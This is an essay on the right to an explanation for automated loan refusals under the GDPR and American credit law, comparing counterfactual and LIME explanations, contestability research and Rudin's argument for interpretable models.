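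In a draft, the Dutch authority takes the view that asking a language model to explain itself doesn't produce a valid explanation under the GDPR, because the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. In the draft's example, reported by PPC Land, a model that has answered "3" when asked for the square root of 9 might explain that 3 times 3 is 9. This shows why the answer is right, but not how the model arrived at it.

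That argument seems sound when nobody has tested the reason the model gives. It matters less if the lender has already found the reasons another way, for example by removing the note and running the model again, and uses a language model only to put them into plain words. The draft's objection is to self-explanation, and a lender that checks the finished letter against its test results isn't relying on the model's account of itself. ECOA has no special rule on who or what may write the notice. The reasons only have to be specific and accurate, so a lender that hasn't checked them risks sending reasons the model invented.

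### Explaining a rule and justifying it

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025), a paper from VU Amsterdam, raises a more basic objection to all these explanations. It argues that the right to an explanation rests on a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. Lawyers expect an explanation to identify causes and to justify the decision. Most machine-learning models provide only statistical inference, and methods such as counterfactuals don't turn this into a justification. The paper proposes a four-part test, the "legitimacy bridge", for whether an explanation is legally adequate. It accepts that technical explanations can help auditors but considers them an insufficient legal basis for accountability.

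The refused applicant could well agree. They may understand that two years in the job would have been enough and still want to know why two years should matter.

However, the argument overstates what lenders must currently explain. The Court of Justice requires the controller to explain the procedure and principles it applied, but the explanation need not show that they were good ones. American law separates explaining a decision from justifying it even more clearly, since the lender must include a reason such as the age of a car in the notice whether or not it makes sense to the applicant.

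Rules other than the duty to explain can require a decision to be justified. In 2019 the Finnish data protection ombudsman considered the case of Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically excluded credit applicants because of their age. An age limit is very easy to explain, but Mike reports that the ombudsman still objected because age alone doesn't show whether someone is able or willing to pay. A complete explanation would not have answered that objection. The ombudsman also ordered the company to inform people about the logic of the decision, its role in the assessment and its consequences.

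The VU Amsterdam argument is stronger for public bodies, because they have a duty to give reasons for their decisions. Mike cites the legal scholar Hubková, who argues that explaining how a system works doesn't fulfil this duty.

### Four letters to the refused applicant

Suppose the lender's computer applies the two-of-three rule without human involvement, and the income threshold is 30,000 euros or dollars. The lender could send any of these letters.

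| Letter | Enough under the GDPR? | Enough under ECOA? |
|---|---|---|
| A: "We refused your application mainly because of your income and length of employment." | Very probably not | Yes |
| B: "We would have approved you with an income above 30,000, or with two years in your current job." | Arguable | Probably |
| C: "We approve anyone who meets two of three conditions: an income above 30,000, no missed payments, and two years in the same job. You have no missed payments, but your income and time in the job are too low." | Yes | Yes |
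| D: "Our system gives 5 points for sufficient income, 5 for time in the job and 4 for a clean payment record, and approves at 7. You lost points for income and time in the job." | Doubtful | Probably |

Letter A names both principal reasons, and an American lender doesn't have to explain how they affected the decision. But a European applicant couldn't tell from the letter what the threshold was, or that the lender would have accepted either problem on its own. The letter has the same weakness as Klarna's list of data types, although it is at least about this applicant.

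Letter B gives the kind of information that paragraph 62 might allow. Its weakness is that it omits the payment record, which the computer used. Adding "as long as you still have no missed payments" would fix this. A cautious lender would also add the sentence from letter A to make sure that the notice counts as a statement of reasons under ECOA.

With letter C, the applicant knows the whole rule and how it applied to them. The lender might object that the rule is a trade secret, but in the EU it would have to make that argument to the data protection authority or a court. An American lender could send letter A instead.

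Letter D comes from a surrogate that uses the weights LIME produced for this applicant with one choice of settings (5/9, 5/9 and 4/9), multiplied by nine to give 5, 5 and 4 points. Any two conditions together earn at least 9 points and no single condition earns more than 5, so the surrogate gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant. It also gives the right reasons, which is probably all that ECOA requires.

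But the lender's own rule gives one point for each condition, so the letter wrongly suggests that a clean payment record counts for less than the other two. A lender could reply that the applicant can predict every decision just as well from letter D as from letter C, and needs nothing more to understand or contest the refusal. The Court of Justice has not decided whether a procedure with identical results is the procedure "actually applied". On the ordinary meaning of those words it is not, and a lender that knows its real rule has no good reason to describe another one.

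A lender that uses a large neural network has no such rule, and its surrogate model will be wrong about some applicants. The lender could still test whether this applicant would have been approved with a higher income or more time in the job, and send letter B with the results.

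## Can a person contest a decision with the explanation given?

The Court of Justice based the right to an explanation on the right to contest a decision. To contest a refusal, a loan applicant needs a reason to think it was wrong. Letter C contains the lender's whole rule, but the applicant can't tell from it whether the lender should have approved the loan.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the right a similar purpose, which she calls "informed self-advocacy". People should be able to have a say in the rules, adjust their behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Her example of someone who can do none of this is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without being told the charge.

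Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that everyone can reasonably accept. She argues that a right to explanation meets these conditions in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid.

Vredenburgh also thinks that people need to know the reasons for a rule as well as the rule. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same information would not have complained, because they wouldn't have known why employers used the test or whether it was a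 good guide to job performance. Her standard is higher than the law's, since neither the GDPR's right to an explanation nor ECOA requires a lender to justify its rule.

To keep the cost down, Vredenburgh would let organisations describe their rules in general terms, even if the description is only approximately true of a complex model, and give people free access to experts. But if the published rule implies approval and the model refuses, the applicant can't tell whether the lender made an error or the rule describes their case wrongly. Vredenburgh accepts that some opaque procedures should be ruled out when the stakes are high and the decision distributes harms or things people are entitled to.

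### Comparing an explanation with intuition

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people conclude a decision was unjustified by comparing its explanation with their intuitions. Doctors could see that the pneumonia model had gone wrong because they knew that asthma doesn't protect patients. Similarly, when LIME showed that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, anyone could see that snow isn't part of a wolf and guess how the model came to use it.

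Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained that classifier badly, then tested whether explanations helped 27 graduate students judge it. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that explanations can expose an obvious flaw, but the students had some training in machine learning and were judging a model, not a decision about themselves.

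Many patterns are strange without being obviously wrong. Selbst and Barocas note that if the pneumonia model had relied on a history of skin cancer, even a specialist might not have known how to interpret it. They also mention a finding that employees who installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. A rejected job applicant might find that criterion absurd, but the correlation could still be real. Companies use machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition is a poor guide to those patterns. Intuition can also lead people to accept a false pattern because they can think of an explanation for it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model and why they made their choices.

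### Recourse and contesting

An applicant who accepts the refusal can ask what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse. An applicant who contests the refusal argues that the lender should have approved them as they were. Under the two-of-three rule, an applicant seeking recourse might wait until they have been in the job for two years, while one contesting the refusal might show that they have already been there for three years.

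Counterfactuals are much better suited to recourse than to contesting a decision. Selbst and Barocas object that recourse makes the applicant responsible for a bad outcome, because it takes the lender's rule as given. The facts useful for recourse also differ from those useful for contesting a decision. The Finnish man in the Dutch authority's example learned that the lender would have approved him if he had been a woman. This didn't help him get a loan, but it gave him a strong reason to contest the decision.

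### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so the "normatively correct" decision is $y$, which is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who wouldn't.

The lender can't see $y$ in advance, so it sets a threshold $\tau$ for the probability of repayment. The "epistemically correct" decision is to approve if

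$$P(Y = 1 \mid X = x) > \tau$$

where $x$ contains the true facts about the applicant that the lender takes into account. The lender doesn't know this probability either. Its actual decision is to approve if $\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$, where $\hat p$ is its model's estimate and $\tilde x$ is what its records say about the applicant.

Suppose a lender requires at least a 0.8 probability of repayment, and 70% of applicants with certain characteristics would repay. Refusing them all is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect for the 70% who would have repaid. Those applicants can't prove they would have repaid, because they never got the loan.

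These definitions deliberately leave out whether the lender's aims and threshold are fair. They are useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own standards.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues then test the idea that people can contest a decision by comparing an explanation with their intuitions. They pair counterfactuals with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision, LIME with the intuition that a change for the better shouldn't count against someone, and anchors with the intuition that certain facts are enough to settle a case. They prove that even if the intuition is correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant.

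Their counterexamples all use one simple model, which we can apply to income on a scale from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals the applicant's income. The model's estimate is twice the income for incomes up to 0.5, then falls at the same rate to zero at an income of 1. The threshold is 0.5.

| Income | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
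| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that the lender would have approved them at 0.26. They are right to object that such a small difference shouldn't matter, but the refusal stands because the model's mistake is approving people at 0.26.

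LIME finds the same downward slope at incomes of 0.60 and 0.80, which conflicts with the correct intuition that more income helps. The decision is right at 0.60 and wrong at 0.80, so applicants can't use the slope to tell who has a good complaint. An anchor has the same weakness. The model approves everyone with an income between 0.26 and 0.74. A person who knows that incomes below 0.5 should be refused can tell that some of those approvals are wrong, but this doesn't show that the approval at 0.60 is wrong.

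Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a decision tree on the German loan data. It refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. The tree was right for 68% of the test applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for about 70%. The counterfactual is good evidence that the model is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid.

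The proofs concern what a conflict logically implies. An error in a nearby case could still make an error in the applicant's own case more likely, though Freiesleben and colleagues consider it very weak evidence because most models make errors somewhere.

### Equally good models that disagree

The first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think can justify overturning a decision is "predictive multiplicity", which means that models that perform about equally well overall disagree about particular people. Training involves many choices that have little to do with the facts, such as the random starting values, and different choices can produce such models.

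Suppose a lender trains five such models, uses model 1, and approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above 0.8.

| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Models that approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 2 of 5 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 2 of 5 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0 of 5 |

Model 1 refuses all three applicants. For applicant A, if approval is epistemically correct, three of the five models are wrong. If refusal is correct, two are wrong. Either way, at least 40% of the models are wrong about A. The general result, which assumes that the applicant's data are correct, is

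$$P(\text{wrong}) \geq \min\{P(\text{approve}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}$$

where the probabilities are over the models that the lender's training process could have produced. The estimate for B is also 40%, but for a different reason. The models agree that A is a borderline case, whereas they have very different views of B. Five models are too few for a good estimate, since the smaller group can never exceed two of five even if the true split is equal.

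The bound for A means that at least 40% of the five models decided A's case wrongly, not that A's refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, model 1 was right, and models 2 and 4 were wrong to approve A. The bound for C is zero, but all five models could be wrong about C in the same way. A and B can show that their refusals depended partly on chance, which is a strong reason to review the decisions but a weaker reason to reverse them.

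Such disagreements are not always rare. Bordt and colleagues' two diabetes models disagreed in 6% of cases. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report how much models disagree in each applicant's case, and to draw those models at random without regard to the applicant. Otherwise, a lender could choose models that agree with its decision.

### Wrong data and neglected facts

Wrong data are a simpler reason to overturn a decision. Suppose the lender recorded that the applicant had been in their job for five months when it was really three years. With the correct job length and a clean payment record, the applicant meets two of the three conditions, so the lender's own rule requires approval. To keep the refusal, the lender would have to argue that its rule is unreliable.

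The wording of a refusal letter affects whether an applicant can spot a mistake. Letter A mentions "length of employment", and an applicant with three years in the job might assume that the lender wanted five. Letter C states that the minimum is two years, so the same applicant would know that the lender had made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues would also show applicants the data used and let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

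The last kind of evidence a person can offer is a fact that the model never considered. For example, a loan applicant may have been in their job for only a short time because they left one permanent post for a better one. The lender usually has no model that includes this fact, so the applicant has to explain why it makes repayment more likely, and the two may end up negotiating.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that perfect predictions based on more facts lead to no more normatively incorrect decisions than perfect predictions based on fewer. Their proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.8, and 85% of a group would repay. The lender approves everyone and is wrong about 15% of them. A new fact then divides the group into equal halves with repayment rates of 95% and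 75%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 40% of the whole group. The decisions are still better by the lender's standards, because a threshold of 0.8 implies that a bad loan is four times as costly as a wrongly refused one. More evidence can therefore serve the lender's aims while leading it to refuse more people who would have repaid.

### Rights to this evidence under the GDPR

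According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all this evidence when a decision is fully automated. Article 22 lets them express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts. The right to an explanation could cover test runs of the model and information about how uncertain its decision was. Under Recital 71, controllers should also correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

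The case is strongest for wrong data, because the GDPR separately gives people the right to see their personal data and have errors corrected. Test runs are close to the information about different inputs that the Court of Justice thought might be sufficient in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The case is hardest to make for predictive multiplicity, because the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender didn't apply the other four models. A person has the right to express a view, but the lender doesn't have to agree with it.

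Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could be expensive and could expose business secrets, but argue that the right to contest means little without such evidence. They add that a company that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use a lower standard. They consider a decision contestable if the information shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. They also include discrimination as a reason to contest, which Freiesleben and colleagues recognise but set aside.

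Huang and Grote grant that one counterfactual can be enough to contest a decision. A rejected applicant has grounds for a challenge if the employer would have interviewed him had he been white, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

They argue that people can't rely on receiving the counterfactual they need, because the employer has an interest in mentioning the year of experience instead. Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals, because a model might still reject an applicant if only their race is changed to white or only their sex to male, but accept them if both are changed. Two characteristics give three combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

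Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of an applicant's debts is out of date. A counterfactual about her debt-to-income ratio would reveal the error, but the bank might give her one about something else. Asking her to check the record would be simpler.

Other errors take expert knowledge to spot. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him contest the prediction only if he, or someone advising him, knows this.

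They propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and query the model several times, with help from a case worker. The number of queries has to be limited because the answers can reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. Selbst and Barocas warn that someone who tries a few changes to a complex model's inputs may settle on a simple rule that fits those results but is false elsewhere. A case worker could reduce that risk but would add to the cost.

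The two 2026 papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision as inaccurate, while Huang and Grote ask what would justify reviewing it for any serious error. Both conclude that a person cannot dependably challenge a decision using a single counterfactual chosen by the lender.

### Taylor's doubts

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable because they could help people pursue their goals and check whether decisions are fair. She also grants that, in simple systems such as decision trees, it may be possible in principle to find the factors that made a difference. But she raises three problems for the claim that people have a right to explanations.

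First, such factors may not be reliably available for complex models, though she calls this an open empirical question. Second, people sometimes need to know why a factor matters. A bank might use a long loan history as evidence of responsible borrowing or because it correlates with wealth, but an automated system has no reasons of its own. Third, a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced.

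The first problem is less serious for individual refusals than it sounds, because a lender can change an input and rerun even an opaque model. The second does limit what anyone can learn from the model, but people at the bank chose the variables and what to predict, and the law could require them to give their reasons. As for the third, ECOA already makes American lenders explain refusals by human loan officers.

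Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead, for instance by whether they consistently favour the rich. She admits it is unclear how well this would serve all the purposes of explanation. Checking outcomes could reveal discrimination that no single applicant would notice, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose start date is wrong. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also reject a general right to explanation because they consider it often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, but they accept that explanations are sometimes useful.

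### What recipients do with explanations

There is little evidence from people who received explanations about their own cases. The best example in this debate comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing.

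According to Vredenburgh, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own debt notice once campaigners had publicised the method. The method was simple, and people knew when they had worked. An applicant refused by a neural network has neither advantage, unless the problem is a wrong entry in their file.

Vredenburgh gives no figures for how many people succeeded. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on proofs and examples, and Huang and Grote rely on hypothetical and individual cases. Neither paper shows how often explanations lead to successful challenges. Researchers could measure part of this by giving volunteers loan files with known errors, sending them different refusal letters, and counting how many volunteers find the errors.

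## Should important decisions be left to models simple enough to explain exactly?

Letter C could give the lender's whole rule because it fits into one sentence. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for all decisions with serious consequences, instead of adding post-hoc explanations to opaque models. Her reasons are that post-hoc explanations are unreliable and that opaque models are rarely more accurate.

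### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model in every case, a lender could use the explanation instead. So if the lender still needs the model, the explanation must differ from it in at least some cases. And if the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, no applicant can tell whether theirs is wrong.

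This argument works against a surrogate meant to replace the whole model, but not against an explanation that covers only some cases. For example, "We refuse everyone with your income and time in the job, whatever their payment record" is exactly true of the two-of-three rule, but it covers only two of the eight kinds of applicant, so the lender couldn't use it in place of the rule.

Rudin gives a similar example in an appendix. A lender's model might contain hundreds of grounds for refusal, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of accounts in arrears. Few people could take in the whole list, but any ground that applies to an applicant is an exact reason for refusing them.

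The lender can read that reason from the list. With a neural network, someone has to prove that the model would refuse everyone who fits the reason, and finding that proof can be intractable. So an opaque model's decision can have an exact explanation, but the lender needs extra work to confirm that it is exact.

Rudin also objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different variables. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the tool's scores and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself. She would call such a formula a "summary of predictions" instead of an explanation.

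### How much accuracy does a simple model give up?

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful variables. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make errors. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

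Her general argument is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, which is also why equally good models can disagree about one applicant. The more such models there are, the more likely one of them is simple. This argument is plausible but not a proof, so it needs to be tested on real data.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found almost no gap between models' scores on answers to a health survey. An explainable boosting machine, the additive model made of boosted trees, scored 0.8430. XGBoost, a widely used program for ordinary boosted trees, got the same score, and TabICL, a large pretrained network, got 0.8440. TabICL took about 19 minutes to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second.

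Other comparisons are less favourable to simple models. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost beat plain additive models on 5 of 10 datasets when predicting categories and on 12 of 14 when predicting quantities. A more flexible additive model, in which a variable can have different curves for different groups of cases, typically closed about a third of the gap. The interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) did slightly worse than XGBoost on four datasets and about as well on two.

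Results for credit vary too. Studies usually report them as an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which combining many models consistently raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

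Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, found that two interpretable models performed comparably to XGBoost on Lending Club loans. They trained the interpretable models on only the ten variables that SHAP ranked as most important in the XGBoost model, which cut the number of variables by 88.5%. An error in the SHAP values could lead to a worse choice of variables, but it couldn't make the interpretable models' explanations false.

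Some models are simple enough to work out by hand. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) turns boosted trees into a table of points, with little loss of accuracy in many cases. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expertise, but thinks a flawed decision is worse.

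### Testing explanation tools on credit files

The most detailed study of explanation tools in lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), from FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and researchers at Stanford. The researchers used the credit records of about 650,000 credit card applicants, training four models on half of the data and testing them on the rest.

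| Model | Variables | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |

XGBoost would rate the defaulter as riskier in about 87 of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, compared with about 82 for logistic regression. A large lender would care about that difference. But XGBoost also had far more variables, and the neural network did worse than logistic regression on the same 44 variables.

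Technology companies supplied six more models. One used only 20 variables and a method designed for interpretability, and another combined four methods closely related to logistic regression. The study doesn't report which company model got which score, but the lowest was 0.844, so each of these two models closed at least 47% of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost.

The study mainly tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source tools such as LIME and SHAP. In one test, the researchers looked for people who resembled a refused applicant on the variables a tool had named, and checked whether the model would refuse them too. In another, they improved the named variables and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Some tools did clearly better than random or closely correlated variables, even for complex models, while others did no better than random. The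 difference between good and bad tools was larger for complex models.

The good tools also mostly agreed with each other once the researchers grouped related variables, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. This counts against the view that post-hoc explanations of credit models are always useless. But a tool can beat a random choice without giving the accurate reasons the law requires, and the researchers had no correct answers to compare the tools with. Their data provider also hid the descriptions of some variables, so they couldn't test the reasons that would appear in a refusal letter. They did not assess the value of using an interpretable model instead.

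### Proving the reasons for an additive model's decision

Even an additive model can be hard to explain exactly if its variables are continuous and its components are neural networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works in practice for models of moderate size. It searches for the smallest sufficient reason, but lets the other facts vary only within a limited range.

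Suppose a refused applicant is 2 points below the pass mark. Within the permitted range, changing income could add at most 3 points, time in the job 1.5, the payment record 0.4 and savings 0.3. If only income stays fixed, the other three could add 2.2 points, enough to pass. If income and time in the job both stay fixed, the other two could add only 0.7, and the refusal would stand. Income and time in the job together are therefore a sufficient reason for the refusal, though no single fact is sufficient by itself.

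The difficult step is finding the most that each variable could add. Each component network takes only one variable, so it is small enough for a verification program to analyse separately. The method then ranks the variables and searches for the point in the ranking where the reason becomes sufficient. With 20 variables, the search takes about five checks of the whole model, even though there are over a million possible sets of facts.

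The researchers compared their method with a cheaper one that tries 1,000 evenly spaced values instead of proving a limit.

| | Credit data | FICO home-equity loan data |
|---|---|---|
| Average facts in a proved reason | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Average time to prove it | 133 seconds | 318 seconds |
| Average facts in a sampled reason | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Average time to sample it | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Sampled reasons that passed verification | 31% | 25% |

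Most of the sampled reasons failed because sampling can miss a narrow peak in a component's curve. A model can therefore be explained incorrectly even if its curves fit on a page. Sorting each variable into a few bands, as scorecards do, would avoid the problem.

The proved reasons hold only within the chosen range around the applicant's details, so the lender couldn't write "whatever your payment record" unless that range covered every possible record. Verification programs also can't yet handle the largest models.

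### Text and images

Rudin accepts that the choice of method matters much more for images and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels or sound. No one has a short list of rules for reading an X-ray, for example. For such data, she proposes making part of the network interpretable. She describes an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can see which heads were matched without knowing why they were scored as similar.

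In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) thinks Rudin's choice between an opaque model and a simple one is often no longer available for text: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes using a language model only to extract facts from documents and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts specify in advance. The network would draw the conclusion and send inconsistent facts back to the language model to be checked again.

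The lender could do something similar with its loan files. A language model would find the applicant's income, missed payments and start date, and the lender would apply the two-of-three rule to them. The staff member's note could then affect the decision only by distorting one of those three facts, and the applicant could check each of them. The lender would lose any information that fits none of the variables, such as a good reason for changing jobs. Leonelli illustrates his design with a benefit claim but doesn't test it on real cases. He considers the translation from text into variables its most uncertain part.

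### Turning the preference into law

Rudin suggests two possible rules. The first would bar organisations from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. The second would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

A regulator applying the first rule would have to define "equally well". The additive model in the health study would qualify under almost any definition, but the logistic regression in the FinRegLab study wouldn't. The second rule seems better suited to such mixed evidence because it would make lenders try a simple model and show everyone what they gain from a complex one.

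France has a stricter rule for public bodies. On 12 June 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that let authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, on the condition that the authority controls the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it applied the algorithm to them. An authority therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It also can't rely solely on an algorithm whose principles it has to keep secret.

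Unlike Rudin's first rule, the French rule makes no exception for more accurate models. Read literally, its ban on self-revising algorithms doesn't cover a neural network that stops learning before the authority starts using it, but the duty to explain the decision in detail could still rule that network out. The French ruling doesn't bind private lenders, although the withdrawn American circulars similarly treated complexity as no defence.

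### Are people any easier to explain?

In 2019 John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. People can't observe the brain processes behind their own choices, and they sometimes make up reasons afterwards. A loan officer might write "unstable employment" when they were really put off by the applicant's accent. If society accepts reasons from officials without seeing inside their heads, it is unfair to demand a full account of a model's inner workings. The demand could do harm if it keeps a less accurate person in charge. A lender can also rerun a model with one fact in the application changed, which it can't do with a loan officer who remembers the original.

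This is a good objection to requiring a complete mechanistic explanation of every decision. It is weaker against Rudin, who asks lenders to choose a readable model where one performs about as well, because nobody has that choice with human brains. A single model can also repeat the same mistake for every applicant in the country, whereas loan officers make different mistakes.

### Is tested reliability enough?

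The philosopher Alex John London, also in 2019, compared opaque models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Many treatments backed by a convincing theory turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that careful testing for a particular use matters more than an explanation. A lender that followed his advice would choose whichever model best predicts repayment and publish the tests.

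However, lenders can't test their models as well as doctors can test drugs, because they don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. In Blattner and colleagues' training data, the outcome is missing for 142,033 of 312,715 people (45%) because their applications were rejected. The model's accuracy is therefore least certain for the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

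London's argument is stronger where researchers can observe the outcome for everyone, as with many medical diagnoses. Even there, they need to know what to test. Testing the pneumonia model's predictions would not have exposed its flaw. Testing its use in deciding who needed care could have exposed it, but looking at the effect of asthma in the model was much quicker.

### Is interpretability the real aim?

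Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as preventing discrimination or catching errors. If so, it may be better to pursue those aims directly.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) supports her on discrimination. According to the report, lenders have traditionally looked for the variables that contribute most to racial disparities and removed or adjusted them. In FinRegLab's tests, this made models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models found better combinations of accuracy and fairness, without anyone having to explain a model first.

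But some aims require an explanation. Neither a fairness test on thousands of other people nor Taylor's proposal to judge systems by their outcomes would help an applicant correct a mistake in their own file.

### Legal reasons as well as technical ones

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that even an accurate technical explanation isn't enough. A judge has to state the facts and the law and show how they lead to the decision, but nobody asks for a record of the neurons that fired while the judge was deciding. Methods such as SHAP describe how a model reached its conclusion, and Górski argues that someone refused a loan is also owed the reasons that support the conclusion.

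He would read the Consumer Credit Directive's right to an explanation as including this justification. The lender would have to set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. It couldn't cite only a credit score, just as a Polish court can't justify a judgment only by saying that an expert decided the matter. A readable formula wouldn't be enough either, since most borrowers can't do much with a list of weights.

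Suppose the lender wrote, "You have been in your job for five months. We normally require two years, because borrowers with less than that have missed payments twice as often." The applicant could dispute the date, ask for the evidence or argue that their case is different. Letter C allows only the first of these. The Court of Justice, however, has not gone as far as Górski would.

A justification may have little to do with the actual decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. But if the refusal really depended on the staff member's note, a well-argued paragraph about job stability would mislead the applicant even if its facts were accurate. A lender with an opaque model has to find out what the decision depended on before it can defend it, whereas a lender with an interpretable model already knows which rule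 it has to justify.
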